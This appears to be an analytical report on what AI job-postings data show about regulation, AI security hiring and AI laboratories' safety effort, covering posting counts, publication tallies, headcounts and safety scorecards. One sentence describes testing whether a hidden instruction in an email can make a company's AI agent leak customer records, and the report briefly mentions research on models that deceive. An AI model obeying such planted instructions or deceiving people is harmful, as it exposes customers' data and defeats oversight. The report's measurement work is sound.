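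The finding is weak evidence against an effect of regulation, because it covers only 22 countries. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.42 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.4 more than half the time. The shares are also noisy. Luxembourg has one of the highest, but it is so small that a few employers can change its figure.

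Counting national AI laws is also a poor way to measure regulation in Europe. It would classify the Netherlands and Sweden as lightly regulated, even though both are subject to the EU's AI Act and data protection law. Shared advertisement templates add another difficulty, as they did with Ontario's disclosure rule. If a multinational responds to EU law by changing its advertisements everywhere, a comparison of countries won't detect the law's effect.

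Managers' survey answers suggest that regulation does affect hiring, at least in security. In SANS Institute's *2026 Cybersecurity Workforce Research Report* (2026), 95% of organisations said regulatory directives were affecting their hiring, up from 40% a year earlier. A change in behaviour alone is unlikely to explain a 55-point rise in one year, and some of it may come from differences in who answered or how they understood the question. The survey also covered security hiring in general, so it doesn't directly contradict Hiring Lab's result.

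A better test would check whether the share of AI postings that mention responsible AI rises more in countries where a law takes effect than in countries where the law doesn't change. The count would need to exclude sentences that the law itself requires in postings.

### Protecting AI and using AI for security

AI security can mean protecting AI systems or using AI to protect other systems. An engineer might test whether a hidden instruction in an email can make a company's AI agent leak customer records, while an analyst might use a language model to sort thousands of alerts about possible break-ins. Only the engineer's job is evidence that the firm invests in securing its AI.

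Postings often use the same words for securing AI and for using AI in security work. "AI red teaming", for example, usually means attacking an AI model, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. But the training company SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners and found that 61% used AI in red team work, meaning that they used it to help with authorized attacks on any kind of target. A keyword search for "AI" and "red team" would find both kinds of job.

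The best-known figure on AI in security hiring combines them. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), produced by the AI Workforce Consortium, found that 28.5% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries listed AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. The consortium used Indeed's postings and a keyword search modelled on the Indeed AI Tracker.

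The figure mostly shows that employers expect security staff to know about AI. The consortium breaks down skills only for postings it tagged as involving agents. Only 42% of these listed the security of AI models, the skill most clearly connected with protecting AI, while 55% listed Python automation, 46% listed skill in writing prompts and supplying context, and 27% listed AI red teaming. The consortium doesn't give the number of these postings, so readers can't work out how many of the 28.5% concerned the security of AI systems.

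Ontario's disclosure rule took effect halfway through the later period, so it probably raised the G7 total somewhat. But it can't explain most of the increase, because the share had already passed 25% in August 2025.

All eleven member companies have a commercial interest in the subject. For example, Cisco, Google, IBM and Microsoft sell security or AI products, Pearson and Cornerstone sell training, and Indeed sells job advertising. The report recommends that employers and workers invest in AI training. The companies' commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the report's interpretation, though it doesn't make the count wrong.

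Some of the consortium's most striking growth rates rest on very few postings. Postings for "digital forensics analyst" grew by 453%, and the consortium presents the job as a new kind of expert role, investigating AI systems after they fail. It based its description of the job's skills on 197 postings over twelve months across all seven countries. The consortium calls this an early sign of a new role.

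### Two sources that disagree

Another source, CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), counted 235,786 US cybersecurity postings in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the fewest in four years of data. CyberSN took postings from the data provider JobSpikr, which removes duplicates, and classified them by the work they described. CyberSN sells recruitment and workforce planning services to employers, so it has an interest in how they see the market, but reporting a fall in demand doesn't obviously help it sell recruitment.

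The consortium found that G7 cybersecurity postings rose by 9.5% between October 2025 and March 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier. The two reports mostly cover different months, but CyberSN's yearly totals allow a comparison over the same period. Subtracting the first nine months from the full year leaves 72,146 US postings for October to December 2025, down 23% from 93,227 a year earlier. Postings in January, February and March 2026 were also each lower than a year earlier. US postings on JobSpikr therefore fell over the same six months in which G7 postings on Indeed rose.

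Only very fast growth in the other six G7 countries could reconcile the two sources. If half of all G7 security postings were in the United States and these fell by 20%, postings in the other six countries would have to rise by 39% for the total to rise by 9.5%. More likely, the two sources collect different advertisements or define security jobs differently.

The CyberSN and consortium figures also differ on the trend in security postings that mention AI. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) uses CyberSN's data and reports that 14.6% of US security postings mentioned AI or machine learning in the first nine months of 2026, slightly below 15.1% a year earlier. Because total security postings also fell, the number mentioning AI dropped 29%, from about 48,400 to 34,400. In the consortium's figures, the equivalent number for the G7 more than doubled.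 However, CyberSN's monthly share reached 20.0% in September 2026, so the rise may have started later in its data.

| | AI Workforce Consortium | CyberSN |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coverage | G7, October 2025 to March 2026 | US, January to September 2026 |
| Change in all security postings from a year earlier | +9.5% | −26.4% |
| Share mentioning or asking for AI skills, a year earlier | 14.2% | 15.1% |
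| Share mentioning or asking for AI skills, latest period | 28.5% | 14.6% |

CyberSN's data are more useful for jobs that protect AI systems, because they include a separate category for AI security engineers. Postings in this category rose by 268.3%, but *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) reports only about 2,400 in nine months, or 1% of all US security postings. The growth rate implies about 650 in the same months of 2025, so employers added around 1,750 of these postings while total security postings fell by about 84,000.

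Even the published total doesn't show what ordinary firms are doing, because it doesn't separate them from AI developers and security suppliers. A posting for an AI security engineer may come from an AI company that protects its own models, a software firm that sells protection, or a supermarket that secures its customer service agent.

Governance has also become a larger part of security hiring. Governance, risk and compliance jobs made up 14.8% of CyberSN's postings in 2026, compared with 9.4% in the same months of 2023. Their number rose from about 25,700 to 34,900, while total postings fell by 14%. Most of these jobs are about governing security and data in general, and only 19.8% of the postings mentioned AI. Zorz attributes much of the gain to privacy and cybersecurity lawyers. An earlier CyberSN report, described in SC Media's *Cybersecurity job market faces disruptions*, found a 40%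 rise in postings for these lawyers between 2023 and 2024, at a time of new US rules on reporting security breaches.

### Jobs that change without a new title

The 2,400 postings for AI security engineers leave out jobs protecting AI systems under other titles. SANS Institute (2026) screened 10,643 postings on employers' career sites and public recruitment systems in September 2026 to find such jobs. Its guide, published in October, describes ten AI security roles, and reviewers individually read each posting from the employers it names.

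Employers were advertising only four of the ten roles on this list under distinct titles: AI or machine learning security engineer, AI red team engineer, AI security architect, and AI governance and security risk lead. Five were existing security jobs, such as incident responder or penetration tester, to which employers had added AI duties. The tenth had no title yet. A search of job titles would therefore find fewer than half of the ten roles.

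The guide doesn't give the share of the 10,643 postings that involved AI security, and SANS doesn't present them as a random sample, so we can't tell from it how common these jobs are. Geller (2026), in *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance*, reports that businesses were seeking hundreds of AI security specialists, according to SANS's tracker of open jobs. That is compatible with CyberSN's count of about 270 new AI security engineer postings a month. But the tracker also includes people who use AI for security, by directing AI tools in a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks.

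SANS sells security training, and the guide matches each role to SANS courses and certifications. SANS therefore benefits if readers believe that their current job is becoming an AI job that requires new qualifications. But it names the employers, which makes its examples easier to check than those in most industry reports.

A survey of company structures gives some independent support to the idea that firms add AI duties to existing jobs. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) describes research by IANS, which sells research and advice to security departments, and the recruitment firm Artico Search. Among organisations in their sample with at least $10 billion in annual revenue, 65% had a head of AI security, made up of 18% with a dedicated position and 47% that combined it with another leadership role.

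About seven in ten of these large organisations had therefore given the role to someone who also did another job. Many of those leaders probably already worked at the company, so it would not have needed to advertise. Posting data would miss these appointments, or record them only when the leader left and the company wrote a new job description.

The 65% applies only to very large organisations. The share was 9% among organisations with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 6% among smaller ones. Coker's account gives no sample size. If the top group had included 40 organisations, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, which would still leave a large gap between that group and the rest. A more serious concern is that the clients and contacts of a security adviser and a recruiter may well pay more attention to security than other companies do, which would make all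 three figures too high.

A firm may also have a head of AI security without having decided who is responsible for AI. In the largest organisations, the chief AI officer was the executive most often accountable for AI governance, but held that responsibility in only 22% of them. Depending on the size group, 14% to 19% of organisations had no single accountable executive, and 43% to 48% had no plans for a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

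### What a fall in security postings can mean

CyberSN's researchers don't know whether the 26.4% fall reflects weaker demand or a return to normal after an unusual year. Earlier totals give some support to the second explanation. Postings in the first nine months of each year rose 31% from 2024 to 2025, and the 2026 figure was only about 4% below the 2024 figure. Postings in the three quarters of 2026 were also within 1.5% of one another, so the decline seems to have stopped.

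A fall in postings doesn't have to mean that security teams are shrinking. Ignoring reposts and jobs that the employer fills without advertising,

postings = people who leave and need replacing + growth of the team.

Suppose a company has 100 security staff, 15 of whom leave in a year, and wants to add five. It posts 20 jobs. The next year it again wants to add five, but only ten people leave because the job market is weak, so it posts 15 jobs. Its postings fall by 25%, although its team grows by five in both years.

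Executive turnover can delay hiring too. CyberSN's chief executive, Deidre Diamond, told Zorz that security hiring often stalls when a senior sponsor leaves, because new leaders reconsider budgets before hiring. She was explaining why postings for chief information security officers fell by 38.9% in a year and then rose by 19.5% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If she is right, part of the fall was postponed hiring, but this is her opinion and can't be confirmed with CyberSN's data.

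If security departments really are hiring fewer people, firms may, for example, have cut their investment in security, automated some of the work, moved existing staff to new duties, or paid an outside company to do some of it. The invented company below starts with 100 security staff and a budget of $30 million, and it posts fewer security jobs in every case.

| What the company did | Staff costs | Software | Outside services | Total | Security staff | Of whom protect AI systems |
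|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the change | $20m | $6m | $4m | $30m | 100 | 5 |
| Cut investment | $18m | $5m | $3m | $26m | 90 | 4 |
| Automated some work | $18m | $9m | $4m | $31m | 90 | 5 |
| Moved existing staff to AI security | $20m | $6m | $4m | $30m | 100 | 12 |
| Paid an outside supplier | $18m | $6m | $7m | $31m | 90 | 5 |

Headcount alone can't distinguish cuts from automation or outsourcing, because the company has 90 security staff in each case. In this example, the cut can be identified from the total budget, and automation can be told from outsourcing by how spending is divided between software and outside services. Seeing that the company has moved seven people onto AI security requires a record of what staff do, which neither total budget nor total headcount provides. Real cases are harder to tell apart, since automation can also lower the total budget if the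 software costs less than the people it replaces.

Some evidence supports each explanation except a general cut in spending. Automation has the most support, though nearly all of it comes from surveys by companies that sell something related. In SANS's workforce survey of almost 1,000 people, organisations most often reported reducing security analysts (32%), followed by threat intelligence analysts (26%) and incident responders (22%). Much of junior analysts' work is sorting alerts, which AI agents can now often handle. SANS's leaders concluded that AI was mainly reducing entry-level security jobs, according to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026). Pogorelec's *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (2026) describes a report by the security company Barracuda that found experienced staff were affected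 too.

The seniority of the postings only partly fits the automation explanation. In the consortium's G7 data, postings with a senior title rose by 65.0% in a year and those with a junior title by 5.9%. But senior titles made up 6.7% of security postings and junior titles 0.7%, so more than nine in ten postings had neither. Employers may also have added "senior" to the titles of jobs they already offered.

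SANS and IANS found some roles inside other jobs, which supports the idea that firms move existing staff. In SANS Institute's *The Real Crisis Is What Your Team Doesn't Know, Starting with AI* (2026), 60% of organisations reported that their teams lacked the right skills to defend against current threats. Retraining would be a natural response. SANS sells training and so has an interest in this finding, but a firm that believes its staff lack skills may spend more on courses and post fewer jobs.

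Outsourcing is harder to detect from postings. The share of contract jobs in CyberSN's postings rose from 7.8% to 9.2%, which means contract postings fell by about 13% while all others fell by 27%. So firms may be relying somewhat more on temporary staff. But these figures would not capture a company that pays a supplier to monitor its network. If the supplier needs fewer people than its customers did, total postings fall even though every customer is still protected. SC Media's account of CyberSN's earlier report linked declines in some security jobs to both automation and outsourcing, but gave no data that could separate the two.

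In May 2026, Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders in 30 markets to choose up to three investment areas for the next two years, and 36% chose AI-powered defence while 25% chose people. This suggests that money is moving towards tools, which would be consistent with firms spending more on security while advertising fewer jobs. But the leaders didn't say how much they would spend, and Cisco sells AI-powered defence. The survey also concerns AI as a security tool, so a firm could follow these priorities and spend nothing on protecting its own AI systems.

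To settle the question, researchers would need several years of budgets from the same firms, divided into staff, software and outside services, with a separate line for protecting AI systems. They would also need the number of people in each security role and how many came from inside the company. Official US employment statistics can partly help. They count information security analysts across the economy, including those at suppliers, so the total would not necessarily change if jobs moved from customers to suppliers. But the occupation is too broad to show how many of these analysts work on AI.

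Researchers can also check whether a firm has basic protections in place, whoever set them up. Cisco cites a 2025 IBM study of organisations that had suffered data breaches, in which 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Among those that had suffered a security incident involving AI, 97% lacked basic controls on who could access the AI systems. These figures may overstate the problem among ordinary firms, because breached organisations are probably worse protected than average and IBM sells security products. A survey of a random sample of firms would show how many lack access controls. A count of job postings can't show this, because a firm can advertise AI security jobs and still let every employee use its most sensitive model.

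## What do AI laboratories' career pages reveal about their safety effort?

Career pages show which safety jobs an AI laboratory is trying to fill, but not how many people already do that work or what resources they have. The share of open roles that count as safety jobs also depends heavily on the researcher's definition, ranging from 4% to 21% for Anthropic in May 2026.

### What Epoch AI found

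Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the career pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) report in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that, over the previous year, sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Many of these were technical jobs helping customers to use AI. Research roles made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

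The article gives no separate share for safety jobs. The research share is a poor substitute because it includes work on making models more capable and leaves out safety jobs in engineering, security or policy teams.

A laboratory's safety share could fall simply because its sales share rose. When sales roles at Anthropic rose from 17% to 31% of the total, all other roles together fell from 83% to 69%. If safety had stayed the same proportion of those other roles, a safety share of 6% would have fallen to 5%.

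Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team's size can't be inferred from its number of openings. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer might also lead to one hire, ten or none. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 open roles. Roughly 50 of those were in research, but nobody outside the company can tell how many researchers it planned to hire.

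### When the share falls but the number rises

Suppose a laboratory has 200 open roles, 20 of them in safety. A year later it has 600, of which 36 are in safety.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All open roles | 200 | 600 | +200% |
| Safety roles | 20 | 36 | +80% |
| Safety share | 10% | 6% | −4 percentage points |

A critic could report that the safety share of openings had fallen by 40%, the company could reply that it had 80% more safety openings, and both would be correct. The share better shows whether safety hiring is keeping up with the rest of the company, which matters for work that grows with the business, such as investigating misuse by customers. The number of safety openings is more useful for research problems that don't become harder when the company hires more salespeople, such as detecting deception by a model.

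Measuring safety roles as a share of technical openings avoids some of the distortion from sales hiring. If the laboratory had 100 technical openings in the first year and 180 in the second, and all its safety roles were technical, safety would have made up 20% of technical openings in both years. The fall in safety's share of all openings, from 10% to 6%, would then have come entirely from the growth in non-technical hiring.

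### Safety staff who don't come through advertisements

A laboratory can expand its safety team without advertising jobs. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that the leading AI companies separate safety research from the implementation work of building safeguards into products. They fill implementation jobs largely with engineers they already employ, because the work requires knowledge of the company's own systems.

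Research jobs are more open to outsiders, but personal contacts matter a lot. The interviewees had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they wanted people who needed little help. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. A laboratory that recruits this way may never advertise the job. MATS Research has an interest in this conclusion because it runs a fellowship that supplies such candidates. It describes its report as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't estimate how many hires begin with a referral.

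Turnover also affects the number of openings. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. If the companies advertised for replacements, their safety openings would have risen just after their teams had shrunk.

The following invented example combines these effects. Both laboratories start with 100 safety staff, and they fill every job they advertise.

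| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff who leave | 25 | 5 |
| Hired through advertisements | 25 | 5 |
| Hired by referral, without an advertisement | 0 | 10 |
| Moved from other teams | 0 | 10 |
| Safety staff at the end of the year | 100 | 120 |

Laboratory A advertises five times as many safety jobs, but only Laboratory B's team grows.

Standing advertisements also make it hard to infer the number of hires from the number of listings. A laboratory might hire fifteen people from a single listing for "Research Engineer, Alignment", or it might keep the listing up only in case an exceptional candidate applies, much like a ghost job.

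An absence of openings is equally hard to interpret. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, used an AI coding agent to classify jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It reports that OpenAI had an alignment team but wasn't publicly hiring for it, and that OpenAI had only seven research openings across ten named research teams. The article suggests that the teams may have been full, that OpenAI may have been hiring privately, or that it may have moved on from research to products. It favours the last explanation because OpenAI had 31 openings for product engineers. But a company can expand its product teams while keeping all its researchers, so those openings are weak evidence that research had slowed.

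### What counts as a safety job

Researchers who count safety jobs at a laboratory have to decide which kinds of work to include:

- **Alignment research**, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, counts as safety under almost any definition.
- **Evaluations** test what a model can do and how it behaves. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is safety work, but laboratories also use evaluations to find out whether a new model writes better code.
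- **Misuse prevention** tries to stop customers from using a model for crimes such as fraud or cyberattacks. The same staff may also enforce ordinary commercial rules.
- **Information security** protects the company's systems, including its models. It can stop a thief from taking a dangerous model and removing the safeguards, but any large software company needs security staff to protect its customers' data.
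- **Content moderation** deals with illegal or abusive material. It reduces harm to users, but a photo-sharing site with no AI would need it too.

These choices have a large effect. An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), classified 3,156 open roles at 25 companies in May 2026. It put 91 of Anthropic's roles, or 21%, in a group that combined safety and alignment, trust and safety, and legal and compliance. Trust and safety usually covers misuse prevention and content moderation. The 21% share implies that Anthropic had about 430 open roles in total, a figure that can be used to calculate narrower shares.

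| Categories counted as safety | Anthropic's open roles | Approximate share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety and alignment | 18 | 4% |
| Safety and alignment, trust and safety | 66 | 15% |
| All of these and legal and compliance | 91 | 21% |

The website doesn't explain its classification in detail, so these figures are only an illustration. Its count of 130 sales roles at Anthropic is about 30% of the total, close to Epoch AI's 31%, which suggests that at least its broad categories are reasonable. Its interpretation is less reliable. It attributes the 91 roles to the demands of selling to large companies and governments and rules out idealism, but an advertisement for a safety researcher would probably look much the same whichever motive the company had.

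A combined category can also hide differences between laboratories. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* grouped AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering together, and found that OpenAI's openings in this category were for conventional security. A chart of the category alone would have shown OpenAI hiring for "safety" even though it had no public opening on its alignment team. Publishing the categories separately lets readers choose their own definition of safety.

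### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, runs a job board listing roles that it thinks could help reduce the largest risks from AI. Its staff choose the roles individually, which avoids many of the false positives in keyword searches, but any count of the listings depends on their judgement and on which jobs they find.

According to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, the 80,000 Hours job board added an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67%, and set a new record in January 2025. Over the preceding year, 80,000 Hours saw fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind.

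Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. Based on the monthly averages for 2023 and 2024, about 1,870 of these appeared in those two years, which leaves roughly 125 a month from January 2025 onwards. If both counts cover the same kinds of job, postings continued to grow after 2024, but much more slowly than from 2023 to 2024.

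AI laboratories placed only 645 of the 3,654 postings, or 18%. That count includes all of Google's relevant jobs, not just DeepMind's. Anthropic placed 253 of the 645. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed 215, a third as many as all the laboratories together. The board therefore mostly records hiring by nonprofits, governments, universities and smaller companies, and growth in its total doesn't show that laboratories are hiring more safety staff.

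The board tags each job with the main skills it requires, and a job can have several tags. Of the laboratories' postings, 49% had the information security tag, 39% software engineering and 37% research. Across all organisations, research was the most common tag, at 43%. The difference may arise because laboratories find more of their researchers through referrals, as the MATS Research interviews suggest, and advertise more of their security jobs. Excluding security jobs from the definition of safety would remove up to half of the laboratories' postings.

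Changes in how a job board is curated can create a trend in its postings. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has become better at finding jobs. Suppose it found half of all suitable jobs in 2023 and three-quarters in 2024. Its postings would have risen by 50% even if employers had advertised the same number of jobs. In that case, the 67% increase in its postings would reflect growth of only about 11% in the number of jobs (1.67 ÷ 1.5 = 1.11).

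The priorities of 80,000 Hours may also have affected the mix of jobs on its board. Postings that required policy skills increased after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Employers may have wanted more policy staff, or the board's staff may have looked harder for those jobs. Similarly, the decline at OpenAI could reflect a change in the company's hiring or in which OpenAI jobs the board's staff considered useful.

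The 80,000 Hours job board currently lists 39 open safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The anonymous website counted only six safety and alignment roles at Google DeepMind in May 2026. Hiring between the two dates may explain some of the gap, but the 80,000 Hours count also includes policy and security roles.

Collecting every opening directly from employers' hiring systems avoids curation. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) did this on 17 June 2026 and found 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations, 46% of them with explicitly senior titles. This method has a different selection problem, because it covers only organisations whose systems publish openings in a form that software can read. It also works best where nearly every job contributes to safety. The project kept Anthropic separate because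 most jobs there are not safety work, so someone would still have to classify them to count the safety jobs.

### Published safety research

Unlike job postings, which only show that a laboratory wants to hire, research papers are evidence of work it has completed. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, counts publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. The count builds on a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, and covers publications through the end of May 2026.

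| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The institute found no safety publications from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. OpenAI published five in early 2026, so it was still doing safety research, whatever its career page listed.

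Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 86 Anthropic blog posts, 59 OpenAI blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and found that the share about safety had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Anthropic's falling share is compatible with its rising number of safety papers if its output on other subjects grew faster.

But part of Anthropic's decline may come from missing data. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't included. Finke, who had already called the link between publications and a laboratory's real priorities dubious, accepted the criticism.

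Another reader raised a more basic objection, that laboratories publish little of their work on making their best models more capable. Safety research is less commercially sensitive, so it probably makes up a larger share of publications than of actual research. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 projects, of which 10 are about safety. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the other 90, safety makes up 10% of its research but 47% of its publications. A laboratory could therefore raise its published safety share by publishing less of its other research.

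Counting papers doesn't require knowing the total amount of research, but it gives a short paper by two people the same weight as a year's work by twenty. It also misses safety work that doesn't lead to a paper, such as building a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

### Staff numbers

The most direct figure for safety staff at any large laboratory comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. During Elon Musk's court case against the company, Kolter said about 200 people worked on safety there, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. This fairly broad count included teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, prepare for severe risks, train models to follow human values, write rules for model behaviour and investigate misuse. Kolter also told the court that other teams had taken over some of the research of two safety teams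 that OpenAI had dissolved, an internal move that wouldn't appear on a career page.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the safety staff at several companies and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's figures as about 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat notes that Olson's column didn't disclose its counting method or define a safety role. The share also varies widely by company, with reports putting xAI's safety team at two or three people.

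If OpenAI accounts for about 200 of the 373, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have about 170. Yet those two companies published 29 safety papers in 2025, compared with OpenAI's nine. Their researchers may publish more, but it is more likely that OpenAI's 200 includes many people who don't do research, as Kolter's list of teams suggests. Headcounts, like job postings, therefore depend on which roles are counted as safety work.

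Estimates for the whole field also depend on definitions. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 604 full-time staff in technical AI safety, including those at laboratories and nonprofits. For some laboratories, the estimate relied on published research agendas and papers, so it is not independent of the publication counts. The estimate also covered only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Simply subtracting Kolter's 200 from the 604 wouldn't give the number of people working elsewhere.

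The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies directly, asking for the number of technical staff on each safety research team, with each person counted once. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting "10+" people on a team that works on the safety of current products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work without giving their sizes. Z.ai had no papers in the institute's publication count, so a count of zero does not mean that a company has no safety staff.

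### Spending and outside scorecards

Companies disclose some of the money they give to outside safety researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, an independent research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. A Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. These grants support work that wouldn't appear on a career page, but they don't show what either company spends on its own safety staff or computing power.

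The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made a much larger commitment of $25 billion. This covers health and curing disease as well as making society more resilient to AI. The foundation hasn't said how much will go to each, so the full amount is not a measure of safety spending.

Outside evaluators try to judge what companies do with their resources. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the *AI Safety Index*, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. On existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling extremely capable AI, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed.

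The following table puts the main indicators together for four laboratories.

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open safety, policy and security roles (80,000 Hours) | 39 | 28 | 28 | Not listed |
| Safety publications in 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | 20 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Safety staff | No company figure | About 200 (Kolter) | No company figure | 2 or 3 (reports cited by Mentat) |
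| Overall safety grade (Future of Life Institute) | C+ | C | C | F |

Anthropic leads on openings, publications and grades, while xAI does badly on every measure for which it has a figure. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Publications are one of the indicators behind the grades, so the agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it appears. Publication counts and grades also both favor open companies. A company that publishes its policies and research gives the experts something to assess, and one indicator gives credit for answering the institute's survey. A secretive company with equally good practices would probably receive a lower grade.

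Scorecards can still cover things that neither job postings nor headcounts measure, such as whether safety staff have any authority. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also criticised Anthropic for abandoning a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic could abandon that commitment without adding or removing safety jobs.

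## How should forecasters and policymakers use posting data?

Forecasters and policymakers can use data on AI job postings to see which skills employers want and to decide where to look more closely. If postings about AI agents double, forecasters should raise their estimates of agent use only modestly, because postings can double for reasons other than greater use. Better counting would make the data more informative, but postings would still be a poor basis for rewarding companies for their safety work.

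### Who uses the data now

Stanford's AI Index is probably the best-known use of AI postings. Central bank economists tend to use postings differently, to look for effects of AI on hiring. Liu and Webber, at the Federal Reserve Board, tested whether AI adopters post fewer jobs. They call the test part of "an active monitoring process" and plan to continue it. Allen's FEDS Notes article, also published by the Board, relies on three surveys to track adoption itself. European Central Bank staff also used a survey, of around 5,300 firms, to study how AI use relates to hiring plans.

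In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), New York Fed economists compared US postings in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. They reached much the same conclusion as Iscenko and Millet about the timing of the fall in postings. Postings fell further in high-exposure occupations, but the gap began to open before 2022. It also stopped growing after 2023, which doesn't fit the idea that AI is gradually replacing these workers. Junior and senior postings in high-exposure occupations also moved roughly together. The economists concluded that AI might be contributing to the hiring slowdown but was not its main cause.

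Bank of England staff found a similar pattern in the United Kingdom. In January, Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026) reported that new online vacancies were weaker in occupations more exposed to AI. In August, Bank Underground's *Canaries in the column?* (2026) reported a rank correlation of −0.70 between AI exposure and growth in advertised vacancies across 26 occupations. The correlation is strong, but without evidence on when the decline began, it is compatible with the New York Fed's conclusion.

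The UK's statistics office said in reply to an information request that its headline vacancy figures come from a survey of businesses (ONS, 2026). The survey asks only how many vacancies each business has, so the office uses online advertisements for an "indication" of demand by occupation and experience. It makes sense to use the survey for the total number of vacancies and advertisements for the detail it lacks.

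The UK government has also commissioned research on AI postings to inform skills policy. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Donaldson, 2026) searched Lightcast's UK data for 2021 to 2023 using three definitions of an AI job. A narrow search for experts who develop AI matched 0.21% of all postings, a broader search for technical specialists matched 0.45%, and a search that included people who only work with AI tools matched 1.7%. Demand fell in 2023 under all three definitions, by 47%, 29% and 38% respectively. An official could therefore be fairly confident that advertised demand had fallen, but could not be confident about how many AI jobs there were.

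Donaldson lists up-to-date information as a strength of posting data. But the government published the report in January 2026, 25 months after the data ended, so a minister reading it then would have learned about a slump in 2023 and nothing about the next two years. On the same day, the government published the *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report* (2026) from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department. That report uses surveys and interviews to study skills gaps and can cover some of what postings miss.

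The OECD has used postings to compare countries and to develop better methods. An OECD report on 14 countries found that AI jobs made up less than 1% of online vacancies between 2019 and 2022. *Measuring the demand for AI skills in the United Kingdom*, which covers 2012 to 2022, used language-processing software to classify jobs instead of relying on keywords alone. Both datasets end around the time of ChatGPT's release, so they are now more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current policy.

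Companies also quote posting data when they lobby governments. Indeed's *Response to the National Science’s Foundation Request for Information* (2025), a letter advising the US government on its AI Action Plan, reported that the share of Indeed's US postings mentioning generative AI had risen from 0.1% in January 2024 to 0.3% in early 2025. Indeed also used the letter to ask for flexible regulation that avoids "blanket compliance burdens". The company uses AI to match job seekers with employers, so it would benefit from such rules.

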